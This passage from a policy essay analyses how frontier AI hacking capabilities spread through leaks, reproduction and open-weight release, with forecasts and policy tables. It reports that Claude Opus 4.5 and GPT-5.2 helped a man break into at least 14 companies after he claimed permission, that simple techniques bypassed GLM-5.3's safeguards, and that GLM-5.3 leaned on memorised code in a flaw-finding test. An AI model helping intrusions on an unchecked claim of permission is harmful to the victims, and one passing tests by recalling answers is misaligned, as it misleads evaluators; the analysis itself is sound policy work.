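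Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his CV on the server he used for the attacks. He gave the models vague instructions and claimed to have permission for the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open model such as Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

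This is good evidence that ordinary hacking doesn't require a frontier model, but weaker evidence about Mythos. The hacker used closed models through a service, which involves neither copying nor reproduction, and no open model in June could do what Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's browser test. Uren may be right that everyone will eventually have such a model, but it still matters when.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also opposed restrictions but for different reasons. In his April article, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he pointed out that people had raised similar alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that both had passed. He expected open models to take six to 18 months to reproduce a closed capability, and he considered that delay a blessing. He also thought few people would be able to run an open Mythos. He guessed it had about eight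 trillion weights and would need around 100 H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He argued that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them.

The argument about cost has proved weak. GLM-5.3 has roughly 700 billion weights, less than a tenth of Lambert's guess for Mythos, so the cost of running the original was a poor guide to the cost of running a substitute. AISI's figures are further evidence against the argument. One long attack exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though the DeepSeek model also did worse. Lambert's range of six to 18 months has been more accurate. For exploit development the delay was about six months, at the short end of his range, counting from when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

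In the autumn Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of unusual harm. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Lambert thought critics like him had made a testable prediction that looked likely to prove wrong.

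A rush of disclosures, which some called "Black October", then revealed critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a period of expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He still thinks a flaw does harm only if several other things go wrong. For example, an attacker with a Firefox exploit also has to get people to visit a malicious website.

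Lambert's evidence doesn't quite support his claim about April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time. An April release would have given attackers the same tool before any of that work. If the autumn was calmer than people feared, that might be because the danger was exaggerated or because the preparation worked.

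Preparation also requires patching the flaws that are found. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations that run industrial control systems applied patches at least monthly. The average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a confirmed attack had fallen from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026. Five months may be plenty of time for a browser maker that updates its users automatically, but far too little for a water company with equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues patches. The makers of such equipment also seemed to be missing from Project Glasswing.

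On balance, the delay was probably worthwhile, but mostly for large technology companies. Uren is right that it could only be temporary and that weakly defended organisations need help whichever model comes out next. Anthropic has an interest in presenting both its own restraint and its rival's release as important. Its finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time is alarming, but even perfect safeguards would not last long in a model whose weights users can change.

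### Cottier's forecast after four years

Of the numbers in the invented example, the chance of release is the hardest to estimate for real companies. In late 2022, Ben Cottier observed that other groups had responded to closed models by building open ones, as Meta and the makers of BLOOM did after GPT-3, and he expected this to continue for at least five years.

Cottier divided the forecast into two parts. He was 70% confident that at least one developer would stay within a year of the best language models and want to spread its results. He was 80% confident that groups with fewer resources would keep demanding open models strongly enough to persuade such a developer. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 56%.

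With about a year to go, the forecast is correct so far. Several companies have published open-weight models, which have stayed well under a year behind the best closed models on nearly every general measure. Cottier was also right that the leading developers would become more secretive about their best models.

Cottier was less accurate about who would release model weights and why. He mentioned Meta as a candidate, which was reasonable until about 2024, but the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies that use them to win customers. He had imagined a well-funded developer being generous to frustrated researchers. Commercial motives can be stronger than generosity, but they can also disappear faster if a company finds that it earns more by keeping its weights private.

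Cottier also thought it more likely than not that this source of open models would shrink substantially after five years, because either the leaders would be too far ahead to match or the followers would decide that publishing was too dangerous. The leaders look unlikely to be that far ahead by the end of 2027. Zhipu's two-week delay is a small sign that followers may come to see publishing as too dangerous, though the company delayed publishing to run checks rather than deciding against it.

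### Which policies act on which channel

In the invented example, a policy can change the leak risk, the followers' chance of reproducing the capability, or their chance of publishing it. The table shows the effect of halving each in turn.

| Change | Public copy, if the release chance starts at 60% | Public copy, if it starts at 10% | At least one follower reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 24% | 88% |
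| Leak risk halved | 68% | 19% | 88% |
| Release chance halved | 46% | 18% | 88% |
| Reproduction chance halved | 46% | 18% | 58% |

Halving the chance of release and halving the chance of reproduction are equally effective at preventing a public copy, but only halving the chance of reproduction makes a rival less likely to have the capability at all. A government worried about criminals might be content with either, while one worried about a rival's army would want to make reproduction less likely.

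Chip export controls mainly hinder reproduction, by making training runs slower or more expensive, and do much less against copying. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, warned that open weights effectively circumvent the controls, because Chinese developers can download models that they couldn't train themselves. That warning was about American models such as Meta's. Now that Chinese companies publish the strongest open weights, an American release policy would prevent less of this copying. Chip controls still limit what someone can do with a copy, because generating more tokens requires more chips. In one set of AISI tests, letting a model use ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

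Security limits copying by protecting the weights from theft and leaks. It also hinders reproduction if it keeps training code and methods secret. Cottier estimated that published training code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers two months on their largest model, but Meta only two weeks. Secrecy therefore seems to delay weak followers more than strong ones, which is a drawback if the strong ones are the main concern.

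Release policy determines whether and when a finished model's weights become public. A government can influence the companies in its own country, but the first public copy may come from anywhere. If a strict rule stops only one of the three followers in the example from ever publishing, the chance of a public copy drops from 70% to about 57%.

Access rules, such as identity checks and limits on suspicious accounts, make distillation harder. If they reduce each follower's chance of reproduction from 50% to 40%, the chance of a public copy falls to about 61%. The strictest access rule is keeping a model from general release.

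Access rules also prevent some misuse of the service itself, but only until an open model can do the same work. In November, a Russian report in The Geek, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, described tests in which an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of simulated network attacks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best cyber model, which only trusted partners can use.

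Uren prefers measures such as faster patching and better-designed software. These reduce the harm that any copy can do, whoever trained it and however it got out, but they don't affect either channel.

### Questions that keep the channels apart

Forecasting "the spread of AI" as a single curve leads to several errors. A forecaster can avoid most of them by asking a narrower question that names a test, a threshold and someone other than the developer to run the test. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) shows why the choice of test matters. Irregular's researchers had GLM-5.3 look for flaws they had planted in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model made some use of code memorised during training. A question based on that test could resolve "yes" for a model that had partly memorised the answers.

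In the questions below, "the threshold" is a score that the forecaster fixes in advance, on a test that the models can't have seen.

| Error | A question that avoids it |
|---|---|
| Assuming that a capability is public once a second developer has it | By 31 December 2027, will anyone be able to download weights that reach the threshold in an independent test, without asking the developer's permission? |
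| Assuming that nobody else has a capability because no public copy exists | By the same date, will independent testers have confirmed that at least two other developers have models above the threshold, whether or not they have published the weights? |
| Taking possession of a model as proof of the ability to train one | Will this company train a model that reaches the threshold from random weights, without starting from anyone else's? |
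| Applying the average open-closed gap to an unusually large jump | How many days after the announcement of this particular model will an open-weight model first equal its score on this test? |
| Counting from the public launch when the developer finished months earlier | How many days will separate the first use of the model by the developer's own staff from the first public download of an equivalent? |
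| Treating followers that share chips, methods or a regulator as independent | If China requires official approval for the release of model weights, will any Chinese developer publish a model above the threshold within 12 months? |
| Expecting a withdrawal to undo a release | Thirty days after the developer removes the weights, will a complete copy still be available from a site it doesn't control? |
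| Reading adoption as the spread of models or of the ability to make them | How many organisations will have trained a model above the threshold by the end of 2027, however many people use one? |
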